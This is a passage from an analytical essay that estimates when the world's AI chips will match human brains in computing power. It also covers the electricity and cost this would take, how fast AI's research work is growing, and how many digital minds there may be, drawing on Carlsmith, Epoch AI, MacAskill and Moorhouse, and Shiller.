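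However, a trained network can keep most of its accuracy when it moves to another analog chip. *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) tested such transfers. Accuracy fell sharply for networks trained in the usual high-precision way and for those trained to tolerate coarsely rounded weights. But a network trained on an analog chip from the start, with a method that mixes low- and high-precision arithmetic, lost less than 2% of its accuracy. That was a small image-recognition network, and errors could build up differently in a language model with a trillion weights. Engineers can also retune a network after each transfer, which would be far quicker than raising a child even if it took a week per chip.

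Learning would suffer more without digital hardware. Backpropagation works poorly on analog chips because their imperfections introduce errors into the signal used to adjust each weight. *Analog Alchemy* (2024) found that learning on chips with memristors, components whose resistance stores a weight, had not yet reached the efficiency of digital hardware. Merging what different chips have learned would also be harder, since a change that improves one imperfect chip may not suit another. Ororbia and Friston think that artificial general intelligence may require mortal computation, in which what a system learns cannot outlive its hardware. Their case for saving energy is good, but the broad abilities of today's digital models make it harder to argue that machine intelligence requires it.

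A compromise would be to train a model digitally and use analog chips only to run it. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) takes this furthest by proposing hardware with a single model permanently built in. A factory could make many approximate copies, each potentially using far less energy than a digital chip, but upgrading to a better model would require new hardware.

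## The world's AI chips compared with the world's brains

The digital share of the world's computing power depends on how many AI chips there are, how fast they run, how many people there are and how much computing it would take to match one brain. Analysts know the number of chips to within a factor of about two. Plausible estimates for the brain differ by a factor of at least 10,000, so the date when the world's AI chips match its brains depends mostly on which brain estimate is used.

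### How much computing would match a brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can do. He was working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is made of steel. A builder who studies the steel bridge might conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough without learning the smallest number that would do. Similarly, a computer might match a brain with far fewer FLOP/s than Carlsmith estimated.

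Carlsmith gives the most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts the operations needed to model the signals between brain cells. Neurons signal with electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, the connection to another neuron, it usually releases chemicals that make the other neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith assumes that events inside a cell matter to thinking only if they change the signals the cell sends, so a model can leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

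A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. On the estimates Carlsmith finds most plausible, each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, which is slower than many earlier authors assumed. He allows 1 to 100 operations each time a spike reaches a synapse. The low and high ends are then:

10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 operation = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 operations = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

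In the simplest models, a spike just adds the strength of the synapse to a running total, which takes only one operation. The factor of 100 allows for more complicated effects. The model also has to compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which across 10¹¹ neurons again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thinks the same range probably covers learning, partly because many of the changes involved happen more slowly than spikes. He also expects other signals, such as local electric fields and slower chemical messages, to add little. This biology is poorly understood, so he could be wrong on both points. One deep learning model of a single neuron's behavior could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and redundant, so modeling every one may be unnecessary, and Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower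 numbers more convincing than those for higher ones.

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, and scales up. Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, with 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times bigger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵. But Moravec assumed the retina only detects edges and motion, and it does more. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately lead to estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain.

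Carlsmith made a similar estimate from the visual cortex. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ operations to classify a picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second, which is roughly the rate people can manage. To scale this up, he guessed what fraction of the visual cortex does comparable work and how far the network falls short of human vision. His guesses, which he calls "very made-up", give 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

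The limit method uses Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit. At that minimum, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do about 10²¹ ordinary 8-bit operations a second. A brain might exceed this figure if it computes without erasing bits the way a chip does, but several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that matching a brain would take far fewer operations.

Carlsmith only briefly discusses the communication method, which infers the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information around. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's loose comparison with Nvidia's V100 chip suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts counted spikes crossing synapses, multiplied by the ratio of computation to communication in top supercomputers, and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This estimate overlaps with the mechanistic range, but the overlap is weak confirmation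 because both start from the same count of spikes.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is required below 10%. His central figure of 10¹⁵ is about the speed of one H100, so if it is right, the world's AI chips would match its brains when there was one H100-equivalent per person.

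### How many chips there are

The research group Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

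The total covers dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so it leaves out phones and laptops. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It also defines an H100-equivalent by peak speed at 8-bit precision, where an H100 runs about twice as fast as at 16-bit. The calculations below use the more cautious 16-bit figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second.

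Two of Epoch's results imply a newer total of about 33 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026. Its quarterly estimates add up to about 12.6 million by the middle of 2025, and Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold over the following year.

The stock is still growing very fast, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Because most of the stock is recent, it can't keep growing faster than the additions for long, so 2.5-fold is now a better guide to its growth than threefold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. By contrast, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026,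 to about 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### When the chips would match the brains

If each human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brains of 8.2 billion people total 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 total 2 × 10²² FLOP/s. Brains therefore had about 410 times the capacity of the chips, and chips made up about 0.24% of the combined total.

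If the stock of chips grows by a factor of g each year and brains start with R times as much capacity, then

years to parity = ln R / ln g

With R = 410 and g = 3, parity comes after 5.5 years, in mid-2031. Starting instead from 33 million chips in mid-2026 raises the digital share to 0.4% but gives the same date, because the stock has grown at roughly the assumed rate. The table shows how the date changes under other assumptions, all starting from 20 million chips at the end of 2025.

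| FLOP/s to match a brain | Digital share, end of 2025 | Parity if chips grow 3× a year | Parity at 2.5× | Parity at 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 20% | 1.3 years (2027) | 1.5 years (2027) | 3.5 years (2029) |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.24% | 5.5 years (2031) | 6.6 years (2032) | 14.8 years (2040) |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.0024% | 9.7 years (2035) | 11.6 years (2037) | 26 years (2052) |
| 10²¹ | 0.00000024% | 18 years (2044) | 22 years (2047) | 49 years (2074) |

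The date of parity depends much more on the brain estimate than on the chip count. If Epoch's total is off by a factor of 1.5, the date moves by less than five months at threefold annual growth. Using the H100's 8-bit speed would bring parity forward by about seven months. Making the brain estimate a hundred times larger would delay it by more than four years at threefold growth and by more than eleven at 1.5-fold growth. Exponential growth limits the effect of even huge uncertainty about the brain, but the delay would be longer if growth slowed before parity.

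The same calculation can also be used to check company leaders' forecasts. By the end of 2028, Altman's date for parity, threefold growth would give the world about 540 million H100-equivalents. These would equal 8.2 billion brains only if about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s were enough to match each brain. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report a lower projection of about 200 million chips, based on Epoch's figures. If those are H100-equivalents, about 2.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s would have to be enough. Both values are within Carlsmith's main range but well below his central figure. So if Altman meant computing power, his forecast is possible, but only if the brain is fairly easy to match.

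Musk's latest estimate puts parity in 2031 or early 2032, which fits the central figure better. Threefold annual growth from parity in 2031 would bring the biological share below 1% in late 2035.

### Electricity and money

These dates depend on companies being able to power and pay for the chips. The 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch had counted by January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is about 670 watts each. At the same efficiency, 8.2 billion H100-equivalents would draw 5.5 terawatts, more than the roughly 3.5 terawatts that the world's power stations now generate on average.

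The full requirement is higher, because data centers also need power for cooling, networking and other equipment. Epoch estimates that a whole data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. Stanford University's AI Index found a higher ratio, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, with AI data centers using 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, of which the chips used 11.8. With today's average hardware, parity at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain would therefore take at least 11 terawatts.

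Newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, running on 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent including the rest of the data center. Over the previous two years, OpenAI's electrical capacity had grown 9.5-fold and its computing capacity about 17-fold, so its computing per watt rose by about a third a year. If the whole industry started from OpenAI's efficiency and improved at that rate until mid-2031, parity would take about 1.8 terawatts, which is still half of the electricity the world generates now. Power stations and transmission lines usually take years to build.

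The electricity needed also varies greatly with the brain estimate. At 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain, matching the world's brains would take about 82 million H100-equivalents. These would draw about 90 gigawatts at OpenAI's 2025 efficiency, three times what AI data centers were already using. At 10²¹ FLOP/s per brain, today's chips would need about 30 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Matching the world's brains by the dates in the bottom row of the table would therefore require a radically different kind of computer as well as decades of growth.

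Money may be a tighter constraint than electricity. Nvidia's B300 chip costs about $43,000, according to Epoch's data, and is equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, which works out to about $17,000 per H100-equivalent. AI chips have been getting about 30% more cost-effective each year, which would bring that price down to about $4,000 by mid-2031. If the stock triples every year, companies would have to buy two-thirds of the 8.2 billion H100-equivalents in the final year. Those chips alone would cost about $22 trillion, or roughly a fifth of what the world economy now produces in a year.

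Epoch AI estimates that total investment in AI chips and data centers will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, and it already absorbs most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. Epoch sees no guarantee that spending will keep growing rapidly after 2026, and concludes that the leading companies could sustain their recent growth in computing power for long only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. That could happen, but anyone who predicts parity in 2031 using Carlsmith's central estimate is also predicting an economic boom or a collapse in chip prices.

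Parity around 2040 requires much less. If the stock grows 1.5-fold a year and chips keep getting 30% more cost-effective each year, spending has to rise by only 15% a year. By late 2040, an H100-equivalent would cost about $350 and a year's purchases a little under $1 trillion. If computing per watt also kept improving by a third a year, the data centers would need well under 200 gigawatts. Chip-makers may not manage fifteen more years of such progress, but an end to the current investment boom would not by itself keep brains ahead of chips for long.

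### What a count of operations leaves out

AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, which holds the model's weights and a record of the text so far. In a long task, such as fixing a bug in a large program, reading this data can take longer than the arithmetic. If two chips have the same FLOP/s, the one with more memory and faster links to other chips can then do more work.

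Epoch has built an index that estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens of stored text and needs about 1,000 new tokens processed. By this measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, far more than the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit operations. The Russian technology site iXBT reported the details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Nvidia's GB300 can serve eight times as many requests as its older H200, although its advantage in peak operations is much smaller.

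The index is also theoretical. In a test with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, a GB300 handled only about half the predicted load. Epoch expects growth to slow, partly because the coming move from the GB300 to Rubin should raise capacity per chip only about 2.2-fold. Nobody has estimated what a brain could do in these units, so they can't replace FLOP/s in the parity calculation. But they show that the digital total can grow at very different rates depending on the job.

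Many chips are also idle. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that about 20% of China's installed AI chips are operating at any time, with 10% to 30% plausible. These figures come largely from conversations and common wisdom. If 20% were right for the whole world, counting only working chips would delay parity by about a year and a half if computing power triples each year. People also sleep and daydream, but Carlsmith's spike rates for the brain are already averages over time, so a fair comparison would use the chips' average activity as well.

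Some of the busy chips do work that few people would call thinking. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power, and they use part of it to choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. Outside estimates suggest that Meta used about half of its share this way in mid-2025. The median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or under 40% of the 16 million that were probably running. Much of the rest ran smaller companies' language models or systems for generating images, controlling robots and studying biology.

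Even the leading labs use only some of their chips to answer questions. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing power about equally between serving users and research, which includes training new models. Training is more like education than work, but a comparison of total capacity counts it in full. The comparison also counts all 8.2 billion human brains, including those of infants and students, so both totals include capacity that isn't used for work.

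The most serious problem is software. Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to run a system as capable as a brain if somebody had already created one. Creating one takes much more computing, because training means running the system many times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about 5 million games of Go against itself. Training also needs suitable data, and nobody knows in advance which abilities it will produce.

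In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. By Carlsmith's central estimate, that was enough computing power for 400 brains, but nobody had software that could make it do the work of one office clerk. Today's models can do much of that work on far less hardware, and better software keeps increasing what the same chips can do.

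## How fast the cognitive work done by AI is growing

Developers keep finding ways to get more thinking out of each chip, so the cognitive work done by AI can grow much faster than the stock of hardware. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, estimated in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the number of AI workers at a fixed level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grew about 4%.

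### Where the 25-fold figure comes from

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure "AI research effort" by how many human researchers, working remotely, it would take to make the same contribution. They estimated that the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that models of a given ability were getting about ten times cheaper to run each year. Together, these trends would let companies run about 25 times as many models of that ability as the year before. As an example of falling prices, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022. By early 2025, a faster model that scored better on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop.

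The estimate could be too low. It assumes that companies put all their progress into running more copies, when they could run fewer but smarter ones. It also leaves out gains made after the main training, such as those from giving models tools. Anthropic informally estimated that these add another threefold a year, which would raise the total to 75-fold a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI effort is growing at least 600 times as fast as human effort. That ratio compares annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of about 80, since AI effort doubles roughly every two and a half months and human effort roughly every 18 years.

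MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the decade after AI matches human researchers. In their conservative scenario, a shortage of electricity stops training runs from getting any larger. The computing power for running models doubles each year and better algorithms contribute another factor of 2.5, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive scenario, it keeps growing 25-fold a year. Training runs grow more slowly than they do now, but AI systems make up for this by speeding up AI research. This feedback loop would accelerate only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled the software's performance, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think the odds of that are roughly even.

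The formula for the date of parity in chips, ln R / ln g, also works for research. Here R is human research effort divided by AI's, and g is divided by 1.04 because human effort grows by 4% a year. If AI did 1% as much research as humans, it would reach parity in about 1.4 years with 25-fold annual growth and 2.9 years with fivefold growth. The table also includes a much slower case, in which AI effort doubles each year.

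| AI research as a share of human research | Years to parity at 25× a year | At 5× | At 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| 0.1% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 10.6 |
| 0.01% | 2.9 | 5.9 | 14.1 |

When AI will match humans in the amount of research it does depends less on its starting share than on its growth rate. If AI now does 0.1% as much research as humans rather than 1%, parity comes only about nine months later at 25-fold annual growth. If AI effort doubles each year instead of growing 25-fold, parity comes more than five years later. After parity, the human share of research would fall to about 1% in another 1.4 years of 25-fold annual growth.

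If AI does 1% as much cognitive work as human researchers at the end of 2026, that work would have to grow about tenfold a year to match theirs by the end of 2028, the date in Altman's forecast. But his forecast was about all intellectual capacity, and MacAskill and Moorhouse count only about ten million researchers among eight billion people. If everyone thinks as much as a researcher does, then after matching researchers, AI would need roughly two more years to match all of humanity if it grew 25-fold a year, or four if it grew fivefold.

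### Whether costs are still falling that fast

The 2.5-fold figure for computing power still looks reasonable, and may be low. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce running the same model was growing 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for long agent tasks grew faster, at 4.6-fold a year.

Costs have also fallen about as fast as the model assumes. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of math, science and games. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could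 do so for $0.0004. (The score corrects for guessing, so it means about 81% correct answers, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains.)

Multiplying 13 by 2.5 would give 32-fold growth, but this counts some progress twice, because cheaper chips account for part of the fall in cost and also help companies buy more computing power. If chips get 30% more cost-effective each year, the remaining gain is 13 / 1.3, or tenfold, which is the figure MacAskill and Moorhouse used. But their figure also came from prices, so the same correction would cut their 25-fold growth to about 19-fold.

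The bigger problem is that the cost of a given level of ability falls more slowly over time. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the later rate, the number of AI workers at that level would grow no more than about 12-fold a year. Companies may also charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up, in which case some of the early drop reflects shrinking profits rather than more efficient thinking.

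The rate also depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one set of math problems and 3.2-fold on another. Combined with 2.5-fold growth in computing power, these rates would imply between 8-fold and 61-fold growth in AI workers. Users don't switch to the cheapest adequate model whenever a new one comes out, so they save less than these estimates imply.

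### How much code and research AI already does

AI's share of all research is much harder to estimate than its growth rate, and the labs' own figures give only hints. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that teams working on Chrome, Ads and Search had used its Gemini 4 Argon model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. If the teams shipped 135 features instead of 100, the model added about 26% of the total. It could have written nearly every line and still added only that much, so AI's share of the lines of code can greatly overstate its share of the work. But if the teams were already using an older model, AI's full contribution was larger than 26%.

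Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, which write and test programs with little supervision, was doubling about every month by October 2026. This figure measures spending at the prices customers pay, not results. The growth can't stay that fast for long, because a year of it would mean a 4,000-fold increase. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he had been waiting for, though even an intern who does a lot of research usually works on questions that someone else chose.

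Mathematics has changed especially quickly. Epoch AI found that in August 2026, 25% of math preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. About 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may be because mathematicians now disclose AI use more often, but a starting share of 1% now looks low for mathematics.

Workplace surveys show slower growth. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents from large organizations said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tom's Hardware, *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*). In China, use of AI office tools more than doubled in the year to June 2026 (Global Times, *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion*, 2026). But these surveys can miss most of the growth in work, because a company that goes from ten agents to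 ten thousand still counts as one company.

### AI's words and people's words

AI systems handle roughly 400 trillion tokens a day. SanDisk, which makes flash memory and hopes to sell more of it to data centers, estimates a total of 150 quadrillion for 2026, or about 410 trillion a day, according to TechRadar's *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (2026). An industry tracker put the daily figure at 370 trillion in July.

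Other counts are hard to reconcile with these. China alone used more than 500 trillion tokens a day by June, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026), although the official figure for March was 140 trillion. Altman's average of 100,000 tokens per person a month comes to only 27 trillion a day worldwide. The sources probably count different things as token use.

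In 2007 the psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues estimated from recordings that university students in the United States and Mexico spoke about 16,000 words a day. If all 8.2 billion people talked that much, they would say about 130 trillion words a day. At three-quarters of a word per token, 410 trillion tokens is about 310 trillion words, more than twice as many.

However, models read far more than they write. SanDisk describes its total as tokens generated, but that total is close to other counts that probably include the text that models read. Epoch AI assumes eight tokens read for each one written in general use, and 25 for some agent tasks. At those ratios, AI writes 12 to 34 trillion words a day, 9% to 26% as many as people speak. Google handled nearly seven times as many tokens in May 2026 as a year earlier. If AI's writing grew at that rate, it would overtake human speech in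 about 8 to 15 months.

Comparing the number of tokens AI processes with the number of words people speak would reveal little about who was doing more thinking. At each step of a task, an agent typically rereads the record of the task so far. Tom's Hardware reported that more than 85% of agent tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, come from prompts the system has already stored. A consultancy that checked its own coding agents found that 96% of their input was old conversation. A person who reread a page of notes fifty times would not have done fifty times as much thinking. Speech is also a poor measure of human thinking because people can think without talking, as a carpenter might when planning a staircase.

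Token output also depends on the length of the requests. Epoch AI estimated that, at the end of 2025, Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce from 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second running the same model. The low figure is for requests with a lot of input text, such as a large program, and the high figure is for short ones. An hour spent fixing a difficult bug can therefore produce far fewer tokens than an hour of chat.

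Working hours are a somewhat better measure. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run enough of the best agents to match the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With cheaper models, the same chips could match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers. But an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's, and some of this capacity may never be sold.

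### Benchmarks, experiments and people

The main objection to the model is that benchmark scores overstate how much usable work AI can do. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reports that in October 2025 the best agent in a test of real freelance projects produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. Models have improved a lot since then, but the gap between benchmark scores and usable work remains. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI's staff tried six models on tasks from their own jobs, and none met the standard the staff expect of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark performance.

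In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business. The model screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sales reps. Mollick called it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

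MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that benchmarks leave out much of real research, such as choosing between directions, coordinating with other teams and waiting days for results. They expect AI to overcome its weaknesses in such work because training runs can still grow and the commercial incentives are huge.

If a fixed share of AI work were unusable, it would make little difference to the argument. With only a tenth usable, parity with human work would be delayed by about nine months if AI work grows 25-fold a year, or by about a year and a half if it grows fivefold. The need for people to check the work is more serious, because it could permanently limit the ratio of AI work to human work. If every ten hours of AI work need an hour of human checking, people still do at least 9% of the total. Their share can fall below 1% only if each hour of checking covers more than 99 hours of AI work,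 or if other AI systems do most of the checking.

Experiments are the other bottleneck, because extra thinking can't make cells grow faster or shorten the years it takes to see whether a drug has lasting side effects. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fast progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress elsewhere. They also expect AI to design much better experiments, get more out of old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They estimate that making a century of technological progress in a decade would take about a 1,000-fold increase in research effort, or 10,000-fold to allow for these bottlenecks. In their conservative scenario, research effort increases 10-million-fold.

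That margin helps only if more thinking can substitute for experiments. By Amdahl's law, a project that spends a tenth of its time on experiments nobody can shorten can go at most ten times faster, the speedup needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. Many fields spend far more than a tenth of their time on experiments, so to go that fast they would have to run more experiments at once or learn much more from each. The reply is convincing for mathematics and much of computing, but weaker for medicine.

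Still, bottlenecks limit what the extra thinking achieves more than they limit AI's share of the thinking. If a drug company used a million copies of a model to plan a single trial, AI would do nearly all of the thinking, but the trial would still take years.

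## How many digital minds there may be

Even if AI did nearly all of the world's cognitive work, there could be billions of digital minds or none. The number depends on where one digital mind ends and the next begins, and on whether a mind has to have experiences.

### Why counting minds differs from counting work

A company can use one model on one cluster of chips to hold thousands of conversations at once. The number of digital minds would be one if we counted sets of weights, or thousands if we counted conversations, many of them only a few minutes old. This problem doesn't arise when counting people, because each person has a separate brain.

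*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, by Rethink Priorities researcher Shiller (2026), counts each role a model plays as a separate digital mind. If one model plays a virtual friend to each of a hundred people, it counts as a hundred digital minds, because the users deal with a hundred individuals. To qualify, a system needs several of five outward traits: goals that stay consistent over time, a stable personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. Shiller scores each trait from 1 to 3, adds up the scores and squares the total, because he thinks the traits reinforce one another. A virtual friend gets 87% of the maximum and a robot laborer 22%. He chose observable traits because they are easier to forecast than consciousness. These traits will also affect how people treat the systems, whether or not the systems feel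 anything.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) define a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, meaning that it would feel like something to be that system. They count only systems that can benefit or suffer at least roughly as much as a typical human. They would therefore exclude a charming video game character that feels nothing, which Shiller could count as a digital mind. They might also include a system that Shiller would not, such as one that suffered but had no stable goals or personality.

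Neither definition measures useful work. Li and Bye estimate that chips made by the end of 2027 could match the hours of billions of workers, but Shiller's median estimate for 2030 is under 5 million digital minds. The estimates can differ this much because a system can write code or answer questions without lasting goals or a personality.

### How many minds people will want

Shiller made two kinds of estimate, one from demand and one from chips. For demand, he went through possible uses, such as friends, tutors, pets, employees and military drones, and modeled how many customers would want each. The model repeatedly draws random values for when a good enough product appears, how many people might buy it, how quickly they do, and what fraction of the products have enough of a mind to be counted as digital minds. He gives robot pets, for example, a 50% chance of never becoming a viable product.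 If they do become viable, 1% of the target customers buy one at first, and ownership grows by 50% a year until it levels off at around 20%, which takes between seven and eight years.

For the chip-based estimate, he multiplies the world's computing power C by the fraction f that runs digital minds, and divides by the computing power m that each mind needs:

number of minds running at once = C × f / m

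His moderate case for 2050 assumes 3.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s of computing power and gives digital minds 0.01% of it. He sets m, the computing power per mind, at 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, enough for Llama-2 7B, a small language model with 7 billion weights, to process 100 tokens a second. This works out to about 2.3 billion minds. The optimistic case assumes faster growth in computing power and gives digital minds 0.1% of it.

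| Year | Demand, median | Demand, mean | Demand, upper bound | Chips, moderate | Chips, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion | 532 million | 14 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion | 1.7 billion | 113 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 8.0 billion | 63 billion | 2.2 billion | 249 billion |
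| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion | 284 billion |

The demand columns add up the figures for each use, which makes the median low, because any use that is more likely than not to stay at zero adds nothing to it, however large that use might become. "Simulants", characters who live out their lives inside a simulated world, have a median of zero in every year but a mean of 3.6 billion in 2050. Simulants and role-playing partners, such as characters in games, together make up half of the total 2050 mean. The upper bound is too high, because it adds up the 97.5th percentile for every use, as if they all became hugely popular at once.

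Shiller concludes that demand will limit the number of digital minds more than computing power will. People have only so much time for friends, and he expects a virtual friend to be active about six hours a week. Research and other work could employ far more minds, but companies may prefer to use tools that have no personality or goals of their own.

His conclusion depends partly on his assumption that a mind needs little computing power. If each needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for a human brain, the moderate estimate for 2050 falls from 2.3 billion minds to about 3.3 million, far below the median demand of 1.3 billion. But if those 1.3 billion minds were each active only six hours a week, an average of about 48 million would be running at once. Even at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, they would need only 0.15% of the computing power in his moderate case. That case also looks low. If the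 stock of chips triples every year from Epoch AI's count for the end of 2025, it will have about eight times as much computing power at the end of 2030 as Shiller assumes. So he is probably right that chips won't be the main limit, at least for minds that are inactive most of the time.

Demand is harder to predict because it depends on law and social attitudes. Shiller thinks befriending person-like AI could become taboo, or governments could restrict it. Companies might then give their products blander personalities and generic names. But people who dislike the idea at first might change their minds as they get used to it. In that case, companies might give a personality even to products that don't need one, such as operating systems.

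The United Nations expects about 9.7 billion people in 2050. Digital minds would then make up 12% of all human and digital minds on Shiller's median estimate, 55% on his mean and 90% on his upper bound. For humans to make up less than 1%, as in Musk's forecast about intelligence, there would need to be more than about 960 billion digital minds, over three times the highest figure in the table. The digital share is much smaller when measured in hours. If the 1.3 billion digital minds in the median estimate were each active six hours a week and people were awake for 112, digital minds would account for under 1% of the total hours.

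### What experts expect

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about digital minds, which they define as having subjective experience. The group included 18 specialists in digital minds, 18 in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four said they had no specific expertise.

The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that somebody will eventually create one. The median chance of this happening by 2030 was 20%, rising to 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Several respondents lowered their later estimates because a global catastrophe might come first. Most respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience, but expected a machine-learning system with that capacity to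 be created sooner.

Caviola and Saad warn that people who take digital minds seriously were probably more likely to take part in their survey. The differences between groups suggest that this affected the results. The median chance of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among the specialists in digital minds and in AI, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters, though there were only seven forecasters, too few to support a firm conclusion. But in a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for an even chance was also 2050.

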